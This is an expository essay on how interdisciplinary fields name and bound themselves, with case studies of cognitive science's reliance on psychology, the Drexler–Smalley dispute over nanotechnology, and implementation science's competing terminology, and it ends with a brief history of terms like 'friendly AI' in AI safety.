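Abburu and Mukherjee (2024), in *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, compared cognitive science's main outlets with two leading psychology journals from 2012 to 2022. Psychology departments supplied 57% of first authors in *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition* and 59% in *Psychological Science*, a difference that was not significant. The most common keywords were largely the same. The main difference was that cognitive scientists did more computer modelling. Twelve of the society's 16 executive board members had posts in psychology departments.

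Results differ when researchers count everything that uses the name. *What Does the Bibliometrics of an Interdisciplinary Field Tell Us?*, a 2023 study of 4,711 publications, classed about two thirds of them as social science and 41% of those as psychology, or roughly 27% of the total. Carollo and colleagues collected 13,414 publications that mention "cognitive science" in the title, abstract or keywords, and grouped the works these publications cited by which ones were cited together. The resulting network split very clearly into separate clusters, scoring 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. Carollo and colleagues called the literature multidisciplinary and found that since 2000 it had shifted from theories and models towards the body and brain.

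| Measure | Psychology's share |
|---|---|
| Publications on cognitive science in any outlet, to 2017 | about 27% |
| First authors at the society's conference, 2012–2022 (Abburu and Mukherjee) | 50% |
| Authors' affiliations in *Cognitive Science* since 2000 (Núñez and colleagues) | over 50% |
| First authors in *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition*, 2012–2022 (Abburu and Mukherjee) | 57% |
| Submissions to *Cognitive Science* that authors marked as psychology, 2015–2019 (Cooper) | 71% |
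| Articles in *Cognitive Science* that drew on cognitive psychology, 2021 (Coltheart) | 100% |

Cooper's figure is higher than the affiliation figures partly because authors could mark as many fields as they liked. The 27% figure is low because it includes people who use the name but may never have attended the society's conference or published in its journals. The name has therefore spread well beyond psychology, even as psychology has come to make up more of the society and its journal.

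### One science or several

Schunn suggested that the field should call itself the "cognitive sciences", like the biological sciences. The plural would make clear that its departments differ, and might prompt people to study which differences are useful. It would be more accurate than the singular and easy to adopt, since the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* already has a section called "Psychological and Cognitive Sciences". But employers still couldn't tell from the name what a graduate has learned. The plural might also weaken the case for separate departments, because a university that already teaches the six disciplines could reasonably ask why it needs a seventh unit to house them.

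Schunn thought the variety among departments was sensible. A small department can't be strong in six disciplines, so each picks a few and competes for students on that basis. He also argued that variety protects the field, just as growing several crops protects a region from blight. If every cognitive science department relied on neuroscience, a steep cut in neuroscience funding would damage them all.

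Suppose, as a hypothetical example of this protection, that there are ten departments and each specialism has a one in ten chance of losing its funding in a given decade. If all ten departments rely on the same specialism, there is a one in ten chance that they all lose funding at once. If two departments rely on each of five specialisms, and the cuts are unrelated, that chance falls to one in 100,000. On average one department loses funding in either case, so variety makes the loss of the whole field far less likely but doesn't reduce the expected damage.

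This argument has two weaknesses. The main journal and conference rely heavily on psychologists, so a crisis in psychology would affect most of the field even if departments vary. Cybernetics was also at least as varied, yet it dispersed because its members had little to keep them together when they moved apart. Variety helps a field survive a crisis in one part only if the parts have some reason to stay in contact. Cognitive scientists do have a society and an annual conference, which have lasted more than forty years without a shared theory.

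### Did the lack of a common theory lower the quality of research?

Neither side measured the quality of the research. Affiliations, citations and course lists can show who takes part in a field and what they teach, but not whether an agreed theory would have improved the research. The defenders do have one very good example. In the 1980s some researchers proposed connectionism, which models thinking with artificial neural networks and doesn't need explicit rules and symbols. This contradicted what most cognitive scientists then believed. Gentner recalls "scathing dismissals" on both sides, but the journal and the conference accepted connectionist work. In 1985 David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published a learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines, a type of neural network, in *Cognitive Science*, at a time when the leading AI textbooks barely mentioned neural networks.

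Gentner argues that if cognitive science had settled on one framework early, it would have missed connectionism and later work on the body's role in thinking. Goldstone (2019) agrees in *Becoming cognitive science* that attacks on the idea of the mind as a computer left the field stronger. He adds that cognitive science can inspire deep connections between pairs of distant fields even if its disciplines never agree on a theory. But he also calls it "fragile and perhaps inherently unstable", because psychology may absorb it.

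The connectionist example is better evidence for the value of a mixed membership than for the value of having no common theory. By Gentner's count, psychologists wrote about a quarter of the journal's papers in 1978 and over half in 2008. She also reports Cooper's figures, which show that the share of submissions marked as AI or computer science fell from 25.3% in the early 2000s to 11.6% in 2015–2019. Many AI researchers now work in companies on projects unrelated to how people think, and the journal can't do much about that. It can influence its reviewers, who according to Gentner tend to insist that every paper include an experiment on people. Psychologists would see this as ordinary rigour, but it excludes good computer simulations and studies of large bodies of text. A newcomer with an idea as unwelcome as connectionism was might find it harder to publish there now than in 1985, even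 though the field still has no official theory.

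## Nanotechnology: a name that funding widened and its populariser lost

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Cognitive scientists disagree about whether their field is one science or several, but they agree that it is about the mind. Nanotechnologists have disagreed about what the name of their field means, because Eric Drexler, the engineer who made it famous, had in mind one particular kind of machine that did not yet exist.

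According to The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003), the word "nanotechnology" was suggested not by Drexler but by Norio Taniguchi of the Tokyo University of Science, who used it in 1974 for very precise manufacturing. Drexler traces his own idea to the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". Feynman did not use the word in the lecture, and few scientists took much notice of it at the time.

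### Machines that build with atomic precision

Mody (2004), in *Small, but Determined*, describes Drexler as a futurist who had not worked in any of the sciences that later made up nanotechnology. At MIT in the late 1970s he was a protégé of Gerard O'Neill, who promoted space travel, and of Marvin Minsky. He also followed the new techniques of genetic engineering and took living cells as his model. A cell's ribosomes read a strand of genetic material and build a protein one amino acid at a time, in the order the strand specifies. In a 1981 paper and then in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that engineers could design machines, which he called assemblers, to build many other things in much the same way.

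A chemist usually mixes molecules in a liquid, where they collide at random, and chooses ingredients and conditions that favour the right reaction. An assembler would instead hold a reactive molecule and bring it to an exact spot on the object being built, so that a bond could form only there. In one of Drexler's designs, the tool pushes a small carbon fragment into a strained bond on the object, twists 90 degrees to weaken its own hold on the fragment, and pulls away without it. By repeating steps like this, assemblers could make a huge range of objects, including more assemblers. Drexler expected enormous benefits, but he also warned that machines able to copy themselves posed "basic threats to people and to life on Earth". In 1986 he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California to help society prepare.

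### How the US government defined the word

The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative dates from 2001 and now involves 20 departments, agencies and commissions. According to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the initiative defines nanotechnology as work that takes place at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, uses properties that appear because of the small size, and involves control at the atomic scale. Only the last criterion recalls Drexler, and it doesn't require a machine that builds anything. Almost every laboratory science has something to study in this size range, from viruses to the parts of a computer chip.

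The initiative's funding since 2001 comes to nearly $47 billion, including the request for 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). Agencies spent $2.25 billion in 2024, and the president asked for $1.45 billion for 2026. Each agency decides which of its programmes count as nanotechnology, and the council adds up the results; Congress does not provide the money as a single sum. NASA's figure now includes work by its science directorate that earlier reports left out, so the total can rise without anyone starting a new project.

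Achievements can be relabelled as nanotechnology in the same way. The National Science and Technology Council's report highlights metal-organic frameworks, the porous crystals whose development won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Chemists discovered them in the late 1980s, more than a decade before the initiative began, though federal agencies later funded Omar Yaghi, one of the three winners.

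### Who took up the label

Drexler (2003), in *From Nanotech to Zettatech*, complained to a working group of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, that people were using the word *nanotechnology* "to re-label a diverse and often little-related collection of research efforts". His examples included fine particles, thin fibres and microlithography, the technique used to print circuits on chips. He thought the word's two meanings had become confused. His own proposal had given it a reputation for promise and danger, while laboratory research made it seem like something already happening. Many researchers didn't understand the dangers or plan to keep the promises, and wanted to distance their work from both.

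Stuart (2001), in *Nano Is Today's Premium Prefix*, reported that marketers too were turning to "nano", having recently called everything "smart". Mody notes that some enthusiasts also applied the name to the past, describing glass-making and blacksmithing as nanotechnology because craftsmen had unknowingly produced nanoscale effects.

Drexler was not a neutral witness, but publication records suggest he was right about at least some of the scientists. Alan Porter and Jan Youtie of Georgia Tech collected about 508,000 journal articles from 1991 to mid-2008 by searching for words beginning with "nano" and related terms. The number published each year roughly doubled every five years until 2005. Chemists accounted for much of the shift. In each of the seven main chemistry categories, the share of nanotechnology papers rose by at least 78%, and in one small category by nearly 900%, while the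 share in electrical engineering fell sharply.

Chemists have always made things of this size, so many of them could adopt the label without changing their experiments. Others did take up new work, helped by instruments such as the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image and move single atoms. The counts can't be used to separate the two groups or determine motives. A chemist who writes "nano" in a grant application may simply be using the funder's word. "AI safety" has also widened in meaning as more people have found reasons to use the name.

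### Drexler against Smalley

Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had first drawn Smalley to nanoscale research, and he became a leading advocate of a national programme for it. He came to believe that stories about dangerous self-copying machines threatened public support for this research. By 2002 these stories included an essay in *Wired* by Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*.

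In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that assemblers were physically impossible. He said a machine would need a separate "finger" to control each atom in a reaction, but the fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied in an open letter on the Foresight Institute's website. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, then arranged a further exchange between the two. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced it to readers in December 2003.

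Drexler called the argument about fingers a straw man. He had proposed to position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to each other without help. Enzymes and ribosomes already bring molecules together without fingers.

Smalley agreed that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but he pointed out that they need water. Machines that depend on water could not make silicon, steel, copper or most other materials that modern technology relies on. If Drexler had in mind another chemistry, in which equally selective tools worked without water, Smalley wanted to know what it was and which liquid would replace water.

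Drexler answered that his design contained no enzymes. He described a tiny factory in which computers control conveyors and positioning arms, with nothing drifting in a liquid. Holding two molecules correctly aligned lets them collide more than a trillion times a second until they react, and keeps them away from anything else they might react with. By his calculations, well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second with very few errors. He said building such a factory was a systems engineering problem that would need a coordinated programme.

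In the last letter, Smalley said that pushing molecules together produces a reaction, but usually the wrong one. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and a robot arm can't move in enough ways to guide them. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably was probably "very, very short". He told Drexler he was living in "a pretend world" and accused him and his associates of frightening children.

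Despite the insults, Drexler and Smalley had by the end narrowed their disagreement mainly to how many useful reactions a machine can control by position alone. Drexler had calculations for some reactions but no working device. Smalley relied on his experience of how awkward chemistry is and offered no calculations. He also treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an admission that the idea could not work, which doesn't follow. Progress on the question would have required an experiment rather than more letters.

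The exchange was also boundary work, in Gieryn's sense. Smalley kept returning to "real chemistry", a subject in which he had a Nobel Prize and Drexler had no standing. Drexler moved the question to engineering and claimed Feynman as his founder. Others drew the line more crudely. *Drexler on 'Drexlerians'* (2003), a blog post from the same month, reports that people in the nanotechnology business were proudly marginalising Drexler's followers, and that one of these business people compared arguing with a "Drexlerian" to debating a creationist.

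The magazine's staff also had a part in this. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, call such publications "para-scientific" media, whose writers and editors work close to the scientific journals but also address business people and policymakers. Kaplan and Radin found that people in these media recruited Drexler and Smalley as part of a wider effort to reduce many uncertainties about nanotechnology to two opposed views. The result attracted readers and influenced policy and research agendas.

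The format of the feature supports their reading. The editors called it a "Point-Counterpoint" and asked only whether assemblers are physically possible. A reader might just as reasonably have asked which materials such a machine could handle, how long the work would take, or whether proteins or mechanical arms made the better starting point. Drexler had suggested starting with machines that work in solution, which Smalley might have found more acceptable. But the two men had been quarrelling in public before the magazine approached them, so the editors sharpened an existing dispute.

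### What the 2006 review said, and whether money followed

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and Congress ordered one as part of the regular assessment of the national initiative. The National Research Council placed the subject in a chapter on molecular self-assembly, the process by which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them. Manufacturers already use this process every day, for example to make semi-permeable membranes.

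The reviewers classed Drexler's studies as "visionary engineering analysis". According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, they concluded that the reliability of such manufacturing systems was very hard to predict and that there seemed to be no experiments to support a prediction. They recommended experiments that could supply "ground truth for abstract models". In Drexler's summary, they found that his analysis rested on accepted science and covered the main technical questions, but that calculation was not enough. Adam Keiper, editor of the technology journal The New Atlantis, thought this summary fair, though he and Drexler were both sympathetic to molecular manufacturing. The reviewers neither endorsed Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible nor treated Drexler's calculations as proof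 that anyone could build them.

In late 2009, around the lecture's fiftieth anniversary, Keiper wrote that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the basic experiments that the reviewers had recommended. An earlier article in The New Atlantis had made a similar complaint about the initiative before the review. It quoted a Republican senator who likened nanotechnology to "building a sculpture atom by atom", and concluded that Congress had wanted at least some spending on molecular manufacturing. Virtually all the money had gone to more ordinary nanoscale research. On this account, politicians voted for Drexler's version of nanotechnology, but agencies spent the money according to the definition based on size.

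Richard Jones, a physicist who wrote *Soft Machines*, replied to Keiper that the story of a hijacked programme was "hugely misleading". He argued that Feynman's lecture had been a loose set of ideas, some of which had already come true in electronics, so there was no single vision to hijack. Researchers had also used scanning tunnelling microscopes to carry out chemical reactions, and Jones assumed that the initiative had paid for some of this. If so, "no money" is too strong. He estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and said that researchers in China, Korea and Japan were ignoring the quarrel and getting on with the work. This suggests that American funders were not the only reason the broad meaning won, since scientists elsewhere were using it too.

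The broad definition had one clear drawback. The 2006 reviewers identified an open question and said how to start answering it, but neither Drexler's supporters nor his critics could point to a programme that had done so. A small, specialised field with its own funding might have tested Drexler's idea and perhaps abandoned it.

### Looking for another name

Drexler had anticipated the confusion and had used "molecular manufacturing" for his original idea since the early 1990s, while others called it "molecular nanotechnology". In *Rename Feynman/Drexler Nanotech to Mechutech*, a proposal on the Foresight Institute's website, Pat Gratton argued that these names had failed because they were long, broad and inaccurate. The general press had never taken them up, so people blamed ordinary nanoscale research for the dangers of assemblers and credited assemblers with that research's progress. Gratton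 feared that this could lead to a boom and bust in funding, or to complacency about the dangers. Gratton suggested giving up the word "nanotechnology" and calling Drexler's idea "mechutechnology".

Drexler proposed the name "zettatechnology" in October 2003. "Zetta" is the prefix for a sextillion (1 followed by 21 zeros), roughly the number of separately designed parts that a hand-sized object would contain if machines built it with atomic precision. He also accepted that the word "nanotechnology" should follow general usage. He said one advantage was that recent computer chips now counted as nanotechnology, which made sweeping fears of it absurd.

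Neither name caught on. *Molecular Manufacturing* (2010), a text by a supporter of the idea, uses "atomically precise manufacturing" and gives "molecular manufacturing" as an alternative. The new names would have had to attract the attention that "nanotechnology" already had, and the small group that needed them had no agency or journal to make anyone else use them. A press officer had little reason to write "zettatechnology" when readers already knew "nano". McCarthy had an easier time with "artificial intelligence" because he named his project before anyone else had a stake in the term.

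### Did a common label produce joint research?

Journals adopted the new vocabulary as well. *Fullerene Science and Technology*, founded in the 1990s to publish work on the carbon cages Smalley had helped discover, added nanotubes and carbon nanostructures to its title in 2002. Lucio-Arias and Leydesdorff (2007), in *Knowledge Emergence in Scientific Communication*, compared the journals linked to it by citations before and after the change. The group shrank from 18 journals in 1996 to 14 in 2004, counting the journal itself, and lost its cluster of physics journals. The broader title did not bring a wider readership, at least within two years. However, the number of papers in the journal dropped sharply around the time of the change, which would have reduced its links under any title.

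Heimeriks and Leydesdorff (2011), in *Emerging Search Regimes*, used factor analysis to find the five journals at the centre of nanotechnology in 2008, much as Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff had done for AI. Two had "nano" in their titles, *Nanotechnology* and *Nano Letters*. The other three were *Advanced Materials* and two applied physics journals.

| Area | Papers in 1998 | Papers in 2008 | Growth | Authors per paper, 1998 to 2008 | International papers, 1998 to 2008 |
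|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 4,695 | 10,823 | 131% | 4.4 to 5.1 | 57% to 68% |
| Biotechnology | 597 | 954 | 60% | 3.6 to 4.6 | 44% to 62% |
| Genomics | 1,619 | 2,526 | 56% | 4.7 to 6.0 | 61% to 74% |

Nanotechnology had the fastest growth in papers and the slowest growth in team size, about 17% compared with 28% or 29% in the others. We would expect this if it was mostly existing teams that adopted the label. However, team size doesn't measure the mix of disciplines, since five chemists make as large a team as a chemist, a physicist and three biologists.

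Joachim Schummer, a philosopher of science, examined this more directly in 2004 by analysing co-authorship in over 600 papers from "nano" journals in 2002 and 2003. He found no particular pattern or degree of interdisciplinarity. Nanotechnology looked multidisciplinary because many disciplines published in it, but most of the work stayed within one discipline, and the disciplines had little in common apart from the "nano" prefix. The papers appeared only a year or two after the national initiative began, so many must have come from projects planned earlier.

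Porter and Youtie reached a more favourable conclusion in 2009 by looking at citations. Of the papers in chemistry journals, 91% cited at least one article in materials science, 77% cited one in biomedicine and 58% cited one in physics. These percentages show that nanotechnologists read outside their own subjects, but the test was easy to meet, because one reference was enough and the average paper from 2008 had 34.

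They therefore also calculated an "integration score" for samples of about 900 papers from different years:

I = 1 − Σ pᵢ pⱼ sᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of a paper's references that go to subject i, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between subjects i and j, which is 1 when they are the same. The sum runs over every pair of subjects, including each subject paired with itself. A paper that cites only one subject scores 0. If a paper splits its references equally between two very similar subjects (s = 0.8), the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.1. If the two subjects are quite different (s = 0.2), it is 0.4.

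Nanotechnology papers from 2008 averaged 0.64 for interdisciplinarity. Georgia Tech's summary of the study gives 0.65 for nanoscience and nanotechnology, 0.64 for organic chemistry and 0.60 for electrical engineering. Porter remarked that much research outside nanotechnology was comparably interdisciplinary.

The most useful comparison follows one subject, atomic, molecular and chemical physics, over time. In 1995 its papers averaged 0.56 whether or not they concerned nanotechnology. By 2005 the nanotechnology papers averaged 0.61 and the subject as a whole 0.60. The national initiative began between those dates, but the label seems to have made almost no difference to how widely these physicists read. Porter and Youtie also mapped the subjects of nanotechnology papers in 1991 and 2005, and the two maps looked much alike. They called nanotechnology "a multidisciplinary collection of fields"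 and left open whether those fields were converging.

This is consistent with Bettencourt and Kaiser's finding that most nanotechnology authors joined a single network of collaborators. A network can be connected even if most of its members stay within their own disciplines, because a few materials scientists who write papers with both chemists and physicists are enough to link the two groups.

Funders did pay for joint work directly. From 2001 the US National Science Foundation gave grants to interdisciplinary teams in nanoscale research and required at least three co-principal investigators per project, so applicants had to find partners whatever they called their subject. Comparing these teams with similar researchers whose applications failed would show whether the grants created lasting collaborations, but the citation studies did not do this.

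Mody described nanotechnology in 2004 as a "community of communities" whose members struggled to agree on a definition and seldom claimed that their kinds of expertise were interchangeable. By Whitley's test it was probably not a field, since a chemist who worked on nanotubes still needed other chemists to think well of the work. These researchers did share costly equipment for making and examining very small things. In 2025 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the initiative and recommended that Congress rename it the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure, which would preserve the initials, and make renewing and expanding laboratories and instruments its main purpose. By April 2026 the agencies were still considering the change.

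## Implementation science: a successful journal and a hundred competing terms

Unlike nanotechnologists, who used one word for many kinds of work, researchers in implementation science have used many words for much the same work. They study how treatments already backed by good evidence get into everyday care. A clinical trial might compare patients who take a new drug with patients who don't. An implementation study might compare clinics whose computers remind doctors to prescribe a drug that works with clinics whose computers don't.

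Several older traditions had worked on this problem. *A cross-sectional study of the number and frequency of terms* (McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues, 2010) traces some of the vocabulary to particular countries and professions. American rural sociologists had studied the "diffusion of innovations" since the 1940s, and American nurses wrote about "research utilization". Canadians preferred "knowledge translation", and Australians wrote about the "know-do gap". Hospital staff who tried to raise standards called their work "quality improvement". A 2004 review of how innovations spread through health services drew on 13 fields of research.

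### A journal for scattered work

Martin Eccles of the University of Newcastle and Brian Mittman of the US veterans' health service founded the journal *Implementation Science*, whose first issue appeared in February 2006. In *Welcome to Implementation Science* (2006), they complained that the field's articles were scattered across clinical, public health and health services journals, where they were often hard to find. Those journals also tended to print only final results, without the preparatory work needed to repeat a study. The new journal would publish study plans, theory and methods too. It would be free to read online and would favour no single discipline.

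Submissions to *Implementation Science* rose from 100 in 2006 to 354 in 2011, and published articles rose from 29 to 133 (Eccles 2012, *Editor in Chief changes for Implementation Science*). By 2021, more than 800 manuscripts were arriving each year, according to the editorial *Implementation Science and Implementation Science Communications*. The editors launched a companion journal, *Implementation Science Communications*, in 2020. Armstrong and Sales (2020) explained in *Welcome to Implementation Science Communications* that the field was growing largely through junior researchers, whose smaller studies often fell short of the main journal's rising standard.

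*The Cultural Politics of 'Implementation Science'* credits the journal with bringing separate traditions together and with first pairing the words "implementation" and "science". The second claim is doubtful, because Eccles and Mittman's opening editorial already described "implementation science" as developing rapidly. The work itself also began before the journal, since the US Veterans Health Administration started a programme in 1998 to get research findings into routine care. The journal probably did a lot to spread the name. *A synthesis of implementation science frameworks and application to global health gaps* reports that searching for the phrase in PubMed, an index of medical research, found 141 articles for 2000 and more than 2,500 for 2015.

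### Counting the terms

McKibbon's team studied what authors called this work around the time the journal began. They chose six journals likely to contain many relevant articles, including the *BMJ* and *JAMA*, and drew six more at random from 132 journals likely to contain few. Two members of the team read and independently classified all 2,603 research and review articles that the 12 journals published in 2006, then agreed that 581 were relevant. The team also spent about six months gathering terms from publications, websites and experts, ended up with 100, and used a computer program to search for them in the articles' titles and abstracts.

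Only 46 of the 100 terms appeared. About half of those 46 helped to tell relevant articles from irrelevant ones, because they were significantly more common in one group. The 54 missing terms included "implementation science" and "knowledge translation", McKibbon's own name for the field.

The 100 terms do not all name the same thing, although the study's title asks whether the field is a "Tower of Babel". "Audit and feedback" is a technique in which doctors see a record of their own performance, and "information" and "change" are ordinary words. The sample covers a single year, and most of the articles were written before the new journal had published anything, so the study can't show whether the journal later reduced the variety of terms.

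### Missing studies and drowning in them

The percentages McKibbon and colleagues published let readers calculate what a one-word search of these journals would have found. The program could check 2,594 articles, of which 579 were relevant.

| Search word | Relevant articles found | Irrelevant articles found | Relevant articles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "implementation" | 31 | 32 | 548 |
| "information" | 71 | 246 | 508 |

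A search for "implementation" misses about 95% of the relevant articles. A search for "information" finds more, but only 22% of its results are relevant, which is no better than picking articles at random.

Librarians deal with this problem by joining many terms into one long search, called a filter. *Finding knowledge translation articles in CINAHL* describes filters that the McMaster University researchers behind the count built for CINAHL, a database of nursing research. Their best general filter found 58.4% of the relevant articles (its sensitivity) and left out 64.9% of the irrelevant ones (its specificity).

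Even if those figures stay the same, a much smaller share of the results will be relevant in a large database, where relevant articles are rarer. If 1,000 of 100,000 articles were relevant, the filter would find 584 of them, along with about 34,700 irrelevant ones. A reviewer would have to check about 60 articles for each relevant one and would still miss 416. A filter that catches more has to use very general words. For example, the most sensitive one on McMaster University's *Search Filters for Knowledge Translation (KT) in CINAHL* begins with "therapeutic" and "evaluation".

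Some reviewers have given up on broad searches. *What is the extent and quality of documentation and reporting of fidelity* looked for studies that recorded how closely people had followed a plan for changing care. Because the available filters were so imprecise, it considered only studies cited in 47 existing reviews. Other reviewers list every synonym they can think of. For *Competency profiles for evidence-informed policy-making (EIPM)*, a review of the skills policymakers need to use research, the search in one database joined 23 phrases, from "knowledge mobilization" to "know do gap", but did not include "implementation science".

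### Attempts at a common vocabulary

In 2008 McKibbon's team put the terms and their published definitions on a wiki, hoping that researchers would use it to discuss which terms to merge. McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2013) report in *WhatisKT wiki* that by late 2011 it had about 1,800 visits a month. Visits lasted about 40 seconds, long enough to look up a word. Only 72 people had registered, and nobody outside the project commented on a definition. The team marked a preferred definition for 13 popular terms, and those pages' share of views rose from 36% to 43%, but no one disputed or endorsed the choices.

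McKibbon and colleagues thought that having to register had put people off, and that visitors may not have known how to contribute. They also noted that only 0.02% to 0.03% of visitors to the larger Wikipedias edit anything. At that rate, the wiki's roughly 1,700 monthly visitors would have produced one contributor every two or three months. The lack of contributions is weak evidence that researchers didn't care about the problem, but it shows that a public website was a poor way to negotiate terminology.

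A meeting in Ottawa in 2012 got further. The organisers invited 35 specialists, and 12 came. *Towards a common terminology* (Colquhoun, Leeman and colleagues, 2014) describes how five of them tried to merge four existing schemes for classifying interventions, the things people do to change care. The attempt failed, partly because the terms overlapped and differed in scale. For example, "quality improvement" is a broad approach, while a reminder system is one technique. At least 61 models of how research reaches practice already existed, and the group decided to draft another, overarching framework.

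The revised version asks what an intervention aims to change, what its ingredients are, by what mechanism it should work and how people will deliver it. In a campaign to make nurses clean their hands more often, the ingredient might be the support of a respected colleague, the mechanism a change in the nurses' beliefs, and the delivery a talk on the ward. Bragge, Grimshaw and colleagues (2017), in *AIMD*, compared the draft with 51 existing classification schemes and found at least one of its four parts in 48 of them, but almost any description of an intervention would include at least one. A more useful result was that about a third of 37 published studies never stated how the intervention was supposed to work.

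Bragge and colleagues met to develop a common language but settled for a framework of shared questions. They called it "terminology agnostic" because researchers could keep their own terms and use the framework to explain them to each other.

The most widely used attempt to reconcile these competing terms is the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, or CFIR. Damschroder, Aron and colleagues (2009) built it in *Fostering implementation of health services research findings into practice* by comparing 19 earlier models, merging ideas that had different labels but the same meaning, and separating different ideas that shared a label. The framework lists 37 factors in five groups: the new practice itself, the outer setting (such as funding and policy), the inner setting (such as a hospital's culture), the people involved, and the process of introducing the practice. A researcher who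 asks nurses why a ward has not adopted a screening test can sort their answers into these groups, and someone studying another hospital can use the same groups.

To revise the framework, Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published work using it, and 134 completed the survey (*The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback*, 2022). About 58% thought the framework at least partly more complicated than necessary, but among those who answered the question, 42% wanted to add something and 28% wanted to remove something. By 2025 the framework had 48 factors and 19 sub-factors, according to *The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide*, and other works had cited it more than 10,000 times. Damschroder and colleagues also tell users to replace the revision's broad wording with project-specific language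 where needed. This makes the framework easier to apply but weakens its uniform vocabulary, which was one of its original purposes.

Glossaries have continued to appear. In 2024 a research group at King's College London published NIHR ARC South London's *Implementation Science Research Glossary*, which built on three earlier glossaries and has more than 100 entries. It gives two definitions of "adoption". One is the decision to try a new practice, and the other is the number and proportion of places and staff willing to start it, and how representative they are. If three out of ten clinics take up a screening test, there have been three adoptions under the first definition, while adoption is 30% under the second.

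In *A shared terminology for implementation research impact*, Lukersmith, Salvador-Carulla and colleagues (2026) went further, with a glossary of 189 terms that 32 experts agreed on. They tested it in 35 project evaluations over ten years. They wrote 72% of the definitions themselves because they found many existing ones ambiguous or vague. Each definition may well be an improvement, but researchers now have another glossary to choose from. In *Cross-cultural adaptation of an implementation science glossary into simplified Chinese*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2026) list three current English glossaries and plan to translate the one from King's College.

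### Why some things settled and the words did not

The journal is secure, and its founders' definition of the field is still in use. The name "implementation science" has spread, although "knowledge translation" and other terms are still used. *Improvement science as the engine for the next generation*, a 2026 article from a neighbouring specialty, describes the field as having "solidified" and notes that American funders routinely use some of its categories. *Use of concept mapping to characterize relationships among implementation strategies* reports that a panel of 71 experts agreed on a list of 73 strategies for changing care.

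This agreement may have had a drawback. *Too deductive too soon?* (2026) argues that the early frameworks quickly became standard, although they rested mostly on interviews and similar studies in Western health systems. New researchers then chose from a short list of theories and risked forcing unfamiliar findings into old categories. The paper warns only of what might happen, but that is still a reason not to want every term fixed.

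The journal didn't gather the literature in one place, either. Its editors acknowledged in 2021 that the field's work appears in many venues. *Relevant Journals for Identifying Implementation Science Articles* (Mielke, Brunkert and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of experts from several countries about which journals to search.

Voluntary glossaries probably changed little because the people who would have to change their terms gain little by it. A nurse writing for other nurses can use "research utilization" and be understood, and a standard term would mostly benefit strangers who search for the article later. Funders also have their own vocabularies. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, which paid for the wiki, has an official definition of "knowledge translation", so Canadian applicants had a good reason to keep the term. Genetic toxicologists settled on a few tests after governments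 required them, but no authority has required implementation researchers to use particular words.

Some of the confusion also lies in the concepts, and choosing one word for each idea won't help if researchers can't tell the ideas apart. *Measuring feasibility*, a 2025 article, describes an attempt to produce Bangla versions of three questionnaires on whether a new practice is acceptable, appropriate and feasible. Two bilingual implementation scientists found several of the translated questions indistinguishable. The team then struggled to define each term separately because the ideas "overlapped heavily, even in English".

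Competing terms mainly cause problems for systematic reviews, which collect all the studies of a question and combine their results. Suppose that one team calls a pharmacist's visits to doctors "educational outreach" and another calls them "academic detailing". A reviewer who knows only the first term will leave out the second team's trial. If both teams write only "education", the reviewer may combine these visits with lectures, and the average will describe neither. Colquhoun and colleagues cite reviewers who found that inconsistent descriptions of interventions had made it harder to combine studies. *Overcoming challenges in conducting systematic reviews in implementation science* adds that the results of broad searches take so long to screen that a review may be out of date or inaccurate by the time it appears. Neither paper counts the reviews that reached a wrong conclusion.

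Researchers also overlook earlier work for reasons other than scattered vocabulary. Wilson, Aarons and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the scope and expectations of Implementation Science and Implementation Science Communications*, complained that many new submissions ignore the thousands of existing studies on what helps or hinders a new practice, even though reviews have already summarised much of this work. In response, *Implementation Science* no longer considers single studies of this kind, and the companion journal expects them to fill a gap in the evidence. Unlike a glossary, these rules are binding on anyone who wants to publish in the two journals.

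## AI safety: competing names and disputed boundaries

AI safety has the naming problems of both implementation science and nanotechnology. People who try to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm have called their subject friendly AI, the control problem, AI alignment, AI safety and AI existential safety. They also disagree about whether "AI safety" covers biased lending software and self-driving cars that crash, or only AI systems that could endanger humanity.

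### From friendly AI to alignment

The term "friendly AI" came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) recounts that the institute at first hoped to build an advanced AI itself. Yudkowsky expected that a machine able to improve itself could quickly gain "nearly absolute physical power over our world", in which case everything would depend on whether it was benevolent. "Friendly AI" therefore described a future machine and its motives, and left out the AI systems of the time and the people who might misuse them. The institute later turned to studying the dangers, and is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

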